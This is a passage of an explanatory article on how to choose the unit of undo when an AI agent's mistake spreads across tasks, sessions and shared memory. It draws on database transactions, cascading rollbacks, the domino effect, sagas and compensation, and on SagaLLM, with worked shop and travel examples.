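# Choosing the unit of undo when an AI agent's errors span several tasks

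## What an undo unit is, and why errors across tasks make it hard to choose

An undo unit is a set of actions that a person or program either undoes or keeps as a whole. In a word processor, the unit is usually a few typed words. When a bank moves money between two accounts, its database treats the withdrawal and the deposit as one unit, because undoing only one would create or destroy money. In both cases, a programmer chose the unit in advance. AI agents now carry out long runs of work across files, databases and email, often with no predefined unit, so whoever cleans up after a mistake has to decide how much to undo.

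### Steps, tasks, sessions and shared context

A large language model (LLM) can only produce text on its own, but an LLM agent can also use tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) describes the loop in which an agent acts. The model writes a request for a tool call, such as reading a file or sending an email. The software around the model, called the harness, finds the request in the text, checks that the agent has permission, runs the tool and passes the result back. The model reads the result as part of its context (the text it has in view when it writes) and requests the next call.

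A step is one tool call. A task is one piece of work that a user asked for, and a session is one continuous run of an agent, which may include many tasks. Commercial products use similar nested units under other names. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, an "item" can be a single tool execution, a "turn" is the agent's work on one user input, and a "thread" is the lasting container for a session (Chen, 2026, *Unlocking the Codex harness*). The match is loose because one task may take several turns.

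These units differ a good deal in size. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, sometimes more than 100. A session of 40 steps is therefore ordinary, and undoing all of it to remove one bad step also undoes the other 39.

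Shared context is information that several tasks or agents read and write, such as a memory store, a plan or a common file. Designers have usually been able to ignore it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, points out that most agents start each task afresh, so any false information an agent holds is lost when the task ends. If an agent has lasting memory, its mistake can outlast the session and spread to agents that had no part in it.

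### An example: dollars and euros

Suppose a shop keeps its books in dollars and buys from a supplier that lists its prices in euros. An agent mistakes the listed prices for dollars and records this in a memory store that it shares with the shop's other agents. If one euro is worth $1.10, the agent should enter a €50 item in the books at $55, but it enters $50.

- In task A, the agent saves the note and updates 200 product costs on the strength of it. A colleague notices that 5 of the costs look odd and corrects them by hand, without looking for the cause.
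- In task B, the same agent computes shop prices from the 200 costs and emails them to 40 customers. The 5 prices that rest on the colleague's corrections are right, and the other 195 are too low.
- In task C, still in the same session, the agent repairs a shipping label. This has nothing to do with prices.
- In task D, on the next day, a second agent reads the note, works out how much stock the budget will buy, and places an order with the supplier. The bill will be 10% higher than the agent calculated.

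Then somebody discovers the mistake. There are four natural places to draw the boundary of the undo.

| Undo unit | What it takes back | Good work lost | Damage left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step: saving the note | The note | None | 195 wrong costs, 195 wrong shop prices, the emails, the stock order |
| One task: A | The note and the 200 cost updates | The colleague's 5 corrections | 195 wrong shop prices, the emails, the stock order |
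| The session: A, B and C | The note, the costs, the shop prices, the label repair | The 5 corrections, the 5 correct shop prices, the repaired label | The emails, the stock order |
| Everything that drew on the shared memory: A, B, D and perhaps C | The note, the costs, the shop prices, the stock order | The 5 corrections, the 5 correct shop prices, any stock the shop needed anyway, perhaps the label | The emails, any cancellation fee |

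The colleague's corrections disappear in three of the four rows because the table assumes the simplest kind of rollback, in which someone restores a copy of the cost table from before task A, and that copy predates the corrections. A more careful tool would restore only the costs that still match what the agent wrote. This would save the 5 corrections, but the tool would need a record of every value the agent wrote.

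The last row includes "perhaps" because "drew on the shared memory" can mean opening the memory store or using a particular note from it. If the log shows only that task C opened the store, the label repair must be undone, even though the agent never used the note for it. If the log shows which notes each action used, task C can stay. The undo then follows dependencies, which link each action to the actions whose results it used. In database theory, undoing dependent actions in this way is called a cascading rollback.

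Cases like this happen without AI. Akkuş and Goel (2010), in *Data Recovery for Web Applications*, mention a major electronics retailer that entered a wrong price for one product and had to fix the price and cancel all the purchases that depended on it. After a similar error, another retailer shut down its services to work out what the error had affected.

### Undoing too much, undoing too little

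An undo can reverse too much, taking back sound work that did not depend on the error, or too little, leaving in place actions or effects that did. A larger unit can make both mistakes at once. In the example, rolling back the whole session removes a good shipping label, because a session groups actions by time rather than by whether they depended on the note that carried the error. It also leaves the stock order standing, because the order belongs to a different agent's session.

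It also matters when someone finds the mistake. If they had found it on the first evening, deleting the note would have prevented the stock order, but a day later the order had already been placed and deleting the note would not cancel it.

Akkuş and Goel found that recovery in ordinary web applications can undo too much or too little. Restoring a backup undoes too much because it loses every legitimate update made since the backup. Tracing dependencies avoids some of that loss, but a coarse trace links requests that are independent, and undoing those also loses good data. A trace that covers only the database, and not the application above it, can miss real links and leave the data inconsistent. Akkuş and Goel chose the user's request (roughly one click or form submission) as their smallest unit of recovery because it is the smallest logical unit of interaction with the application and because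 requests are relatively independent of each other, unlike tasks that share a memory store.

Here, "inconsistent" has its exact meaning from database theory. A state is inconsistent if it breaks an invariant, which is a condition that must hold whenever work is considered finished. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a system's state as a set of records together with assertions about their values. Gray calls these assertions consistency constraints, but "invariants" is a more common word for them.

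Suppose the shop's invariant is that every shop price equals the product's cost plus a fixed margin. After task B, this holds for all 200 products, even though 195 of them have wrong costs. Undoing task A alone restores the old costs but leaves shop prices based on the new ones, so the invariant fails for nearly every product. Undoing task B as well restores the invariant, but if the shop also promises that its prices match the latest ones it emailed to customers, it now breaks that promise 40 times.

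Whether a partial rollback is safe depends on which invariants apply, and agents rarely have a list of them. Mraz and colleagues note that invariants vary from task to task. In a coding task, an obvious one is that the program must compile and pass its tests. Elsewhere they are often implicit, and systems check them late. A shop, for example, may well have no automatic check for a mismatch between an email and a price table.

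### Effects that someone can restore, compensate or neither

Every row of the table lists the emails as remaining damage. No choice of undo unit fixes this, because undoing an action does not always reverse all its effects.

Gray sorted actions by this property in 1981. "Unprotected" actions, such as work on temporary files, do not need to be undone. The system can and must undo "protected" actions, such as ordinary database updates, if the transaction fails. "Real" actions, such as dispensing cash, cannot be undone. Even a protected update becomes final once its transaction commits, and only a further transaction can then alter its effect. If a payroll run pays someone too little, for example, the remedy is a second payment. Gray compares this to the practice of bookkeepers, who annotate an error and add a compensating entry rather than alter the books.

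Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply a similar scheme to LLM agents. They have four classes:

- Idempotent actions, by which they mean ones that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file. These need no undo.
- Reversible actions, which have an exact inverse. An agent that created a file can delete it.
- Compensable actions, which have no exact inverse but allow a second action that makes the result acceptable. An agent can cancel a ticket for a fee.
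- Irreversible actions, for which no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, such as a settled financial transaction or the deletion of unique data without a backup.

They argue from these definitions that a better planner or a stronger model cannot remove the burden of compensation once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants. Only using different tools, or reordering the work so that final steps come last, can reduce that burden.

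In the shop, someone can restore the 200 costs from a saved copy, but can only compensate for the stock order, by cancelling it or returning the goods. The emails are harder to classify. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, and they test whether the final state is acceptable. That is reasonable for the price offer, but the email had other effects. A customer who has read the low price still knows it after a correction, and may have turned down another seller because of it. An email that has been read therefore has an irreversible effect, even when the sender can compensate for part of it. An action's residue is what remains after an attempt to undo it.

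Such actions seem to be rare among individual tool calls. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude assigned the labels. The researchers could not link calls into sessions, so the figure does not show how many tasks contain an irreversible call. If these calls were spread evenly, about 8% of ten-step tasks and 27% of forty-step sessions would contain at least one. These are rough estimates because irreversible calls surely cluster in some kinds of work, but a larger undo unit is clearly more likely to include one.

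### Three places where state lives

A rollback also has to reach the state it is meant to change, and an agent's work leaves state in several places. Mraz and colleagues distinguish three scopes: the agent, the orchestrator (the program that assigns tasks to agents and tracks them), and everything outside those two.

| Scope | In the shop | Who can see it | How to revert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's context, with its belief about dollars | The agent only | From a sandbox or a snapshot |
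| Orchestrator | The record that tasks A, B and C are finished | The orchestrator | Directly, since the orchestrator owns and logs it |
| External systems | The cost table, the emails, the supplier's order book | Everyone with access | By discarding the change if it was only staged (held back for approval), otherwise by compensation |

The shared note could belong in either of the last two rows. If every agent reads and writes memory through the orchestrator, the orchestrator can detect each access. If the memory is a separate database, it is another external system.

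The agent's own context is the easiest of these to rewind. Zhai and colleagues treat it as data that a program can always cut back to an earlier point. Codex has a command for this, "thread/rollback", which OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documentation describes as dropping the last few turns from the context held in memory. But rewinding only the context can make matters worse. If the shop's agent loses its record of task B after the 40 emails have gone out, it may well send them again. For this reason, Mraz and colleagues say that reverting a task means returning all the systems it touched to the same logical point. Each system may define versions in its own way, or have none. Mraz and colleagues add that aborting one agent's work must not undo another's, which rules out restoring a whole database to yesterday's copy while other agents are using it.

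Little existing work goes this far. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offer any rollback mechanism, and even that count combines three different operations: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect on the outside world. They expect the last to be rarer still. *DART* (2026), a paper on recovery for agents that use tools, notes that earlier research usually assumes the unit or scope of a rollback is already known. It examines when a rollback that is mechanically possible is also semantically valid, meaning that the result still makes sense. For example, the shop could copy back its 200 old costs, but that would be a mistake unless someone also dealt with the prices computed from the newer ones.

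Mraz and colleagues leave open whether aborting a long-running agent task should cover the whole task, individual tool calls, or reasoning steps in between. They also leave open when an orchestrator should roll back and when it should let an agent repair the partial effects instead. In the shop, the agent might make a repair by converting the 195 remaining costs at the correct rate, recomputing the prices and sending a correction to the 40 customers, without restoring any earlier state.

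## Database transactions: fixing the unit before work starts

Programmers who use database transactions choose the unit of undo in advance, so nobody has to choose it after a failure. A program tells the database where a transaction starts and ends, and the database guarantees atomicity, which means that either everything in between takes effect or nothing does.

*Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems* (Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, 1987) describes three transaction commands: Start, Commit and Abort. In its example, a program that moves money between two accounts reads the first account's balance and aborts if it is too small. Otherwise, the program subtracts the amount from the first account, adds it to the second and commits. An abort undoes everything the transaction has done. A commit guarantees that the transaction will never be aborted and that its effects will survive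 a system crash. A cash machine should therefore dispense money only once the withdrawal is certain not to abort.

The invariants determine how much a transaction has to include. A transaction may assume that they hold when it starts and must ensure that they hold when it ends, but it can break them in between. For example, some money is missing from the books between the two writes of a transfer. If the invariants change, the units may have to change too. Bernstein and colleagues imagine adding the total of all balances to the bank's database. A program that paid money into one account used to be a complete transaction, but now it must also update the total, or it will leave the database inconsistent.

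### How a log lets the database undo

Databases commonly provide atomicity by keeping a log. In the version Gray describes, each change produces a log record with the transaction's name, the time, the object, and its old and new values. The record also links to the same transaction's previous and next records. To abort a transaction, the database follows these links and restores the old values.

The system may crash halfway through an undo and have to start it again, so each undo step must be safe to repeat. Gray solves this by giving objects version numbers. Before restoring a value, the database checks the version number and skips the step if it has already restored that value.

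Crashes are only one reason to abort a transaction. Gray estimates that even on perfect hardware and software, at least one transaction in 100 would fail because somebody entered wrong data or lacked authorization. The database may also abort a transaction, for example when two transactions are each waiting for the other. Programmers get the undo mechanism anyway, so they can use it whenever the input looks bad.

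### Why a correct undo can still leave a wrong state

The log is enough if transactions run one at a time. If they overlap, one may use a value that another later takes back.

Suppose the shop from the earlier example buys a product for $5 and adds a fixed margin of $1, so its price is $6. Call the cost x and the price y. Transaction T1 changes the cost to $10. Transaction T2 reads the cost, adds the margin and writes the price.

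| Event | x (cost) | y (price) |
|---|---|---|
| Before either transaction | 5 | 6 |
| T1 writes x = 10 | 10 | 6 |
| T2 reads x and gets 10 | 10 | 6 |
| T2 writes y = 11 | 10 | 11 |
| T2 commits | 10 | 11 |
| T1 aborts, and the database restores x | 5 | 11 |

The price is now $11 for a product that costs $5, even though the database undid T1 correctly and T2's arithmetic was right. T2 calculated the price from the $10 cost that T1 wrote before it aborted. An aborted transaction is treated as if it never ran, but if T1 had never run, T2 would have read 5 and written 6.

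At this point the database has no correct option, as Bernstein and colleagues point out. If it leaves T2 alone, T2's read has returned a value it should not have. If it aborts T2, it breaks the guarantee that a committed transaction will not be aborted.

Isolation solves this problem by making each transaction behave as if no others were running. Gray concludes that a transaction's updates must therefore stay hidden from other transactions until it commits. Atomicity depends on this, because without isolation, T1 was too small a unit of undo once T2 had read its result.

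### Three rules and what they cost in waiting

Bernstein and colleagues define three increasingly strict conditions on a schedule, which is the order in which the operations of several transactions run. All three conditions use the idea of one transaction "reading from" another. Transaction T2 reads from T1 if it reads a value that T1 wrote and T1 has not aborted by then.

A schedule is recoverable if every transaction commits only after all the transactions it read from have committed. The schedule in the table breaks this rule. To follow it, the database would let T2 read 10 and write 11 but delay its commit until T1 had finished. When T1 aborted, the database would abort T2 as well and set y back to 6. T2 waits only to commit, so the two transactions can still overlap, but until T1 commits, all of T2's work may have to be undone.

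Aborting T2 because T1 aborted is a cascading rollback, which Bernstein and colleagues call a cascading abort. If a third transaction had read y, it would have to abort too, and so on. They write that practical systems avoid cascades because the database would have to keep track of which transactions read from which, and because one failure could force an uncontrollable number of other transactions to abort.

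A schedule avoids cascades if transactions read only values that committed transactions wrote. T2 now waits to read x until T1 has aborted, then reads 5 and writes 6, so only T1 has to be undone. The drawback is that T2 cannot begin its calculation while T1 is running.

Even this rule leaves a problem with overwriting. Suppose x is 5, T1 writes 10, and T2 then writes 20 without reading x first. If T1 aborts and the database restores the old value from T1's log record, x becomes 5 when it should still be 20, and T2's update is lost. If T2 then aborts too, the database restores 10 from T2's log record, but 10 was T1's aborted write and x should be 5. The colleague's five corrections in the shop were lost in much the same way as T2's update.

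A strict schedule rules this out by making a transaction wait, before overwriting x as well as before reading it, until every other transaction that has written x commits or aborts. This rule causes the most waiting, but it makes undo simple because the old value in the log is always the right one to restore.

Databases usually enforce such waits with locks. A transaction locks each object on first use, and other transactions that want the object wait. Two transactions may then deadlock, each waiting for the other, and the database has to abort one of them. In 1981 Gray considered deadlocks very rare but noted that their frequency seems to rise with the fourth power of transaction size. Doubling the size of every transaction would therefore produce about 16 times as many deadlocks.

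Strictness makes undo safe, but it does not provide complete isolation. In another example from Bernstein and colleagues, an account holds $1,000 while one customer deposits $100 and another deposits $100,000. Both transactions read the $1,000 balance. The larger deposit writes $101,000 and commits, and then the smaller one writes $1,100 and commits. This schedule is strict, but the $100,000 deposit is lost. To prevent this, a schedule must also be serializable, which means it has the same effect as running the transactions one after another in some order.

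### Smaller units inside a transaction

Without savepoints, one late mistake can mean losing all the work in a long transaction. A savepoint is a marked position within a transaction that the program can return to while keeping its earlier work. If the shop's agent sets one after every 50 of its 200 cost updates and makes an error in update 120, it can return to the savepoint after update 100 and lose only 20 updates.

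However, rolling back to a savepoint undoes every update made after it. If the agent makes an error in update 30 and notices it only after update 200, rolling back to a savepoint before the error also undoes the 170 later updates, even if none of them depended on update 30.

Nested transactions divide the work by its parts instead. In the design that Eliot Moss developed at MIT around 1981, a transaction can start child transactions, which can have children of their own. If a child aborts, the database undoes that child's work, and the parent can try another method. If a child commits, its results pass to the parent but stay hidden from transactions outside the parent. Suppose a parent transaction reprices the catalogue, with one child to convert the costs and another to compute the prices. If the price calculation fails, the parent can keep the converted costs and start a new child for the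 prices. But if the parent aborts, the database also undoes the conversion, because a child's commit becomes final only when the outermost transaction commits.

Gray uses the term "nested transaction" differently. In his travel agent example, the flight and hotel bookings are transactions inside the larger transaction of arranging a trip, but the airline and the hotel see each booking as soon as it is complete. Undoing the trip then requires compensation, such as cancelling a reservation.

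*Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (Randell, Lee and Treleaven, 1978) describes a related, small unit of undo called the "recovery block", a piece of program with an acceptance test and several alternative methods. The system runs the preferred method and then the test. If the test fails, the system restores the state from before the attempt and runs the next method. If every method fails, the failure passes to the enclosing block, which undoes its own work and tries its own alternatives. Since each method starts from the same clean state, its programmer need not know what earlier attempts may have damaged. However, the quality of the test limits how well the scheme works. Randell and colleagues point out that a stock-control program cannot protect itself against data that is valid but incorrect, such as a cost of $50 that should have been $55.

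### Spheres of control: letting the unit grow

Davies and Bjork proposed a more flexible unit in the early 1970s, and Davies described it in detail in 1978. According to *Transaction models (Chapter 4. Transaction processing book)* (2024), a summary of a textbook chapter by Gray and Andreas Reuter, Davies and Bjork started by studying how large human organizations structure their work, contain errors and recover from them.

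Their "sphere of control" is a boundary around effects that someone may still need to revoke. The system keeps effects inside the boundary while it may still have to revoke them, and it records which operations depended on which others so that it can trace the consequences if someone later finds faulty data. When another process uses a result that may still be revoked, the boundary can expand to include that process. In the schedule above, T2 would join T1's sphere when it read x. T1 and T2 would then form a single undo unit, even though no one had declared it beforehand.

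This would have suited the shop with the misread euro prices, where the damage spread through the use of a note, across tasks and sessions. Gray describes a version for databases in which a "general ledger" keeps every past value of every item and the chain of dependencies. When someone finds an error, the system can run a correction and pass the new value to each transaction that relied on the old one.

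Gray also reports that the bookkeeping and the expected poor performance discouraged most people from pursuing it, and that Graham Wood at the University of Newcastle showed that the dependency information grows exponentially. A fixed transaction needs much less of this information, because if nobody can see uncommitted results, the database never has to trace who used them.

### The domino effect

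Spheres of control and cascading rollbacks both need the affected processes to have a usable earlier state to return to. If each process saves its checkpoints independently, there may be no such state.

Suppose two programs, P and Q, start at noon. P saves its state at 1:00, 3:00 and 5:00, and Q saves its state at 2:00 and 4:00. They also take turns sending each other results, one message an hour, from Q's at 12:30 to P's at 5:30. At 6:00, P detects an error and returns to its 5:00 checkpoint.

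The rollback has erased the work behind P's 5:30 message, so Q must return to 4:00. This erases Q's 4:30 message, which P had received before saving its 5:00 checkpoint, so P must return to 3:00. That cancels P's 3:30 message and sends Q back to 2:00. P then has to return to 1:00, Q to noon and finally P to noon, which makes all five checkpoints useless.

This is the domino effect, which Randell described in 1975. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) summarizes it as the danger that a single error could make several interacting processes lose all their ability to recover. In a three-process example from the paper by Randell and colleagues, the amount of work undone depends on where the error occurs. Process 1 can return to its latest checkpoint without disturbing the others. If process 2 returns to its latest checkpoint, process 1 must go back two checkpoints.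 If process 3 has to go back at all, all three must return to the start.

Taking more checkpoints does not necessarily help, because the checkpoints must also line up across processes. Randell and colleagues define a "recovery line" as a set of checkpoints, one for each process involved, that no exchange of information crosses. If all the processes return to such a line, none keeps anything from work that another has undone. The 1975 paper also introduced the "conversation", which guarantees such a line. Each process saves its state as it enters, and none may leave until all are ready. The drawback is again waiting, since the slowest process holds up the rest. Where designers can accept the wait, Randell and colleagues much prefer conversations to searching the records for a recovery line after an error, because there may not be one.

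They allow one exception. If a process receives information but does not rely on its accuracy, as when it only monitors another's progress, the exchange need not force anyone to roll back. The system usually needs an explicit sign of this, because otherwise it must assume that the recipient relied on the information. In the shop, this exception would determine whether task C, the label repair, had to be undone if the agent opened the shared memory but made no use of the note about prices.

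### Messages that leave the system

Q could return to an earlier state when P's message became invalid, but a customer who has read an email cannot. A system must therefore hold any message to the outside world until it can guarantee that it will never roll back to a point before sending it. Researchers who study communicating processes call this the output commit problem.

Databases delay actions that cannot be undone, such as dispensing cash, which Gray calls "real" actions. The database writes them to a log and carries them out after the transaction commits. Each action has an identifier, such as a sequence number, so that the system can resume after a crash without paying out twice. When transactions are nested, Gray and Reuter's rule is to wait until none of the enclosing transactions can roll back. A child transaction that has finished therefore cannot send its email while its parent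 might still abort.

A database cannot withhold a transaction's output until the commit if the transaction needs a user to respond to that output. Bernstein and colleagues consider a program that displays something on a screen and then asks the user for input, which the user cannot sensibly give without seeing the display. Releasing the output early creates dependencies that the database cannot detect. A user may read a figure on the screen and type it into a second transaction. If the first transaction then aborts, the second should abort too, but the database has no record of the connection.

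Communicating processes can also prepare for a crash by making their work repeatable. If P were certain to send Q the same message again after a rollback, Q would not need to roll back too. But a rerun may differ because the program's earlier state does not determine the outcome of nondeterministic events, such as the order in which messages arrive. In some of the methods covered in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002), the system logs these events as well as saving checkpoints, so that it can replay them.

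### Do transactions suit agents?

The first difficulty with wrapping each agent task in a transaction is that the task may take too long. Gray was writing about airline and bank transactions that lasted a second or two, but Mraz and colleagues expect agent transactions to run for minutes or hours. If an agent needs two hours to revise the cost table under the strict rule, nobody else can read or correct the costs it has changed until it finishes. The agent may also need an answer from a customer or colleague halfway through, in which case it cannot hold back its messages until the end.

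Gray foresaw this problem for transactions that last days or weeks, and suggested that they hold locks only while making changes. Other transactions would then see uncommitted results, so undo would have to work regardless of what they had done in the meantime, which rules out simply restoring the old value. This is possible for additions and subtractions. If one agent adds 10 to a stock count of 100 and another then adds 5, the system can undo the first change by subtracting 10, which leaves the correct count of 105. Restoring the old value of 100 would erase the second agent's work. Gray wrote that no one knew how far this method could be generalized. It offers little help with a paragraph that two agents have rewritten in turn.

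The second difficulty is that nobody knows in advance what an agent will read. In its IMS database system, IBM once tried to determine each transaction's inputs and outputs before starting it, but gave up the method in 1973. Locking objects at the moment of use proved simpler and more efficient, and an agent's harness could likewise lock objects when tool calls use them. But Bernstein and colleagues assume that transactions influence one another only through the database, whereas an agent can also pick up information from a conversation, a web page or another agent's summary. Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything an agent observes through its tool calls and task inputs. That record should include the real dependencies, but it will also include many things the agent saw and never used, which will make the undo unit too large.

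Their own experiment shows how missed reads can cause errors. Several Claude agents removed an outdated argument from Django, a framework for building websites, following a plan written by people. The agents made no errors when they worked one after another. When they worked in parallel and respected only the planned order of tasks, they took about 40% less time, but their work had conflicts that the plan did not account for. One agent relied on an attribute that another had deleted, and the problem appeared only in the final tests. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planning model to find the missing dependencies. The repaired plan succeeded and was 1.23 times as fast as working in sequence, a saving of about 19%. In this case, waiting for those dependencies took up roughly half of the time that parallel work had saved. The figures are averages over five runs of a single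 task, so the proportion could easily be different elsewhere.

The third difficulty is rerunning aborted work. Databases can abort transactions because running them again usually takes little time or computation. Rerunning an agent's task takes more, and because a language model samples its output, the new run may go differently and repeat external actions along the way. Mraz and colleagues propose logging every model output and tool response so that a restarted task can reuse them up to the point of failure. They would also give each tool call an identifier that stops a replay from repeating its side effects. This works for a crash but not for an error of judgment, because a faithful replay of the shop agent's work would reproduce its mistaken assumption that the supplier's prices were in dollars. The system would have to stop the replay before that mistake and let the model continue afresh,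 and any later work that relied on the old outputs would be in doubt.

Mraz and colleagues conclude that full serializability does not fit long, nested agent work, but they keep much of the rest of the transaction model. They want each task to carry a transaction identifier into every system it touches, with nested identifiers for subtasks, so that an orchestrator can abort a subtask without aborting its parent. Aborting a task would undo its writes and any tasks that had read them. They accept these cascading rollbacks, which database designers worked to avoid, so that tasks wait for one another less often.

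Even a correctly implemented transaction would not have helped the shop. Task A finished normally, and a cost of $50 that should have been $55 violates no invariant that the database could check, so the transaction would have committed. The mistake was discovered a day later. To still be able to abort task A then, the shop would have had to hide 200 costs until that point from everyone who needed them, including the colleague who corrected five.

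## Sagas: undoing a finished step with a second action

A transaction hides its results until it can no longer fail, which is impractical for a job that lasts hours because everyone else has to wait. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T1 to Tn, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. Other users' transactions can run in between. For each step, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn, which offsets that step's effect. Garcia-Molina and Salem call a job built this way a saga.

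The database guarantees that either every step of the saga completes or compensations make up for the steps that did. If step 3 fails, the database can abort it like any other transaction, which undoes all its changes. Steps 1 and 2 have already committed, so the database runs their compensations in reverse order, C2 and then C1, because a later step may rely on an earlier one. A saga never uses the compensation for its last step, because the saga is complete once that step commits.

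A saga therefore has two nested units of undo. Ordinary rollback undoes a single unfinished step, and compensation undoes the whole saga.

### A trip that fails at the third step

Suppose an agent has $1,000 to book a trip with a $400 flight, a $300 hotel and a $150 rental car. The hotel allows free cancellation, but the airline charges $50 to cancel. When the agent tries to rent the car, none are left.

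| Event | Balance | Bookings in force |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 | None |
| T1 books the flight for $400 | $600 | Flight |
| T2 books the hotel for $300 | $300 | Flight, hotel |
| T3 tries to rent a car and fails | $300 | Flight, hotel |
| C2 cancels the hotel and recovers $300 | $600 | Flight |
| C1 cancels the flight and recovers $350 | $950 | None |

The saga's guarantee holds, because the traveler is not left with half a trip. But the $50 fee leaves a final balance of $950 rather than $1,000, and the records still show two bookings and two cancellations. Other people may also be affected: if the agent took the last seat on the flight, another traveler may have found the flight full and paid more elsewhere.

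Undoing the completed steps this way is called backward recovery. The alternative is forward recovery, in which the system keeps the completed steps and retries the failed one until it works. This suits failures such as a crash or an overloaded server. A saga that can always recover forward needs no compensations, but every step must eventually succeed, and retrying a car booking won't help if the rental company has no car available.

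Savepoints combine the two methods. If the system sets a savepoint after T1, it can cancel only the hotel, keep the flight and continue from there. A conventional program would then run the same T2 and T3 again, which helps only if a car has become available. An agent could instead book a $340 hotel within walking distance of the meeting, which would make the trip usable and leave the agent with $260. Unlike in a single transaction, going back to a savepoint in a saga requires compensations, and each may leave residue.

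A compensation can also fail. If the hotel's website is down when the agent tries to cancel, the trip stays only partly undone. Database researchers therefore require that a compensation, once started, always finishes, even if the system has to retry it after a crash. An agent cannot guarantee this, because retrying won't help if the hotel's cancellation deadline has passed.

### When a compensation is sound

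Sagas give up isolation. Other people and programs can see and use the result of each step before anyone knows whether the saga will succeed.

In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) worked out what a compensation should achieve when that happens. The aim is to undo the original transaction without aborting its dependents (the transactions that used its results), and so avoid a cascading rollback. They judge the result against a hypothetical run in which neither the original transaction nor its compensation happened. In the strictest sense, the compensation works if the dependents alone could have produced the same final state from the same starting point.

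This is true if two conditions hold. The first is that the compensation and the dependents' actions give the same result in either order, as additions and subtractions do. The second, which is easy to overlook, is that the dependents would have done the same things if T had never run.

Suppose a company's travel budget contains $100, and the first step of a saga moves $300 into it from the marketing budget. Another agent sees $400 and buys a $250 ticket, leaving $150. The saga then fails at a later step, and its compensation moves the $300 back, which leaves the travel budget at minus $150. The order of the two subtractions doesn't affect the balance, but the agent would never have bought a $250 ticket with only $100 in the budget. If the company has a rule that budgets cannot go below zero, the compensation has broken that invariant. A better compensation would return the remaining $150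 and record the other $150 as a debt, but the programmer writing it has to know the rule and anticipate that somebody might spend the money.

Korth and colleagues also define a weaker standard, because many applications do not need an exact match. Someone chooses a condition that matters, and if it would have held after the dependents ran alone, it must also hold after the compensation. Suppose the $1,000 for the trip was a shared budget, and a colleague's agent needed $500 from it for a course. The agent checked just after the hotel booking, saw $300 and turned the course down. The compensations later brought the budget back to $950, but by then the course was full. This outcome fails the strict test, because without the trip the colleague would have had a place. It passes the weaker test if the chosen condition is that the budget never goes below zero, but fails if the condition is that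 the company pays for every course it can afford.

Korth and colleagues expect the compensation to undo T exactly if no other transaction has used T's results. Cancelling the airline booking doesn't meet even this requirement, because the airline charges a $50 fee. Their model describes data that the database controls, whereas an agent often has to accept another company's cancellation terms.

### The pivot step

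Some steps have no acceptable compensation. Suppose the airline also sells the flight for $250 with no refund. If the agent buys this ticket first and then finds no car, it loses $250 instead of $50. It should book the hotel and the car first, and buy the ticket only once it has both. If the flight is full by then, it can cancel the other bookings for free, assuming the car company also allows this.

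In this order, the flight is the saga's pivot step, after which the agent can no longer undo the saga and has to finish it. Every remaining step must therefore be one that will succeed if the agent repeats it often enough. Adding the trip to a calendar is a reasonable example, but renting a car isn't, because the company may run out of cars.

A saga with two steps that can't be undone is harder to arrange. If the hotel is also nonrefundable, the agent may pay for one booking and then fail to get the other, whichever it tries first. To avoid this, the agent needs a seller who will hold a reservation or a backup that is certain to be available.

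A programmer who writes a saga in advance can put the pivot, the step after which the saga can't be undone, in the right place. But many agents choose each step only after seeing the last one's result, so they may pass a pivot without recognizing it. The harness can reduce this risk by delaying irreversible calls until the rest of the task is ready, but only if it knows which calls are irreversible.

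### SagaLLM: a model writes the saga

In conventional sagas, programmers write the steps and compensations for each application. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives much of this work to a language model. In its main example, a traveler wants to go from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and back for at most $5,000. After the traveler approves an itinerary, the system generates a workflow of five bookings, with one agent to make each booking and another to compensate for it.

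SagaLLM keeps three kinds of records. The first covers application state, such as confirmation numbers and cancellation policies. The second covers each operation's inputs, outputs, reasoning and compensation. The third is a graph of dependencies, in which each link means that one operation depends on another under a certain condition. For example, a hotel booking might depend on a flight, on the condition that the flight arrives by the check-in date.

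These records support recovery at two levels. If a single operation fails, the system uses the log to run the relevant compensation. If the failure affects other parts of the workflow, the system uses the graph to find the smallest set of affected operations, compensates for them in reverse order and replans that part of the trip. The unit of undo can therefore be smaller than in an ordinary saga, which undoes every earlier step. If the Cologne hotel is full, for example, the Berlin booking may not need to be cancelled. However, the graph has to be accurate, because a missing link would leave an affected booking in place and an unnecessary one would cancel a good booking.

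Chang and Geng describe a rollback as returning the system to its original state. This overstates what a rollback does, because their own travel example allows for cancellation fees.

Their experiments mostly test a different ability, keeping to constraints when a plan changes. They used four problems from the planning benchmark REALM-Bench. In one, a family has to collect relatives, cook a turkey and sit down to dinner at 6:00 p.m. The father then reports that his plane will land at 4:00 p.m. instead of 1:00. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and moved dinner to 6:30, although the problem ruled out all three. OpenAI's o1 respected the constraints but added 30 minutes to a drive in case of traffic.

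SagaLLM handles this problem by having separate agents check the travel and the cooking, each with a small context to make it less likely to lose track of a constraint. When the plane is late, the system returns everyone to their last saved state, cancels the conflicting parts of the schedule and makes a new one. The compensations only remove entries from a plan, with no hotel that refuses a refund or colleague who has already acted on a booking, so the experiment provides little evidence about undoing real actions.

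### Moving compensation out of the prompt

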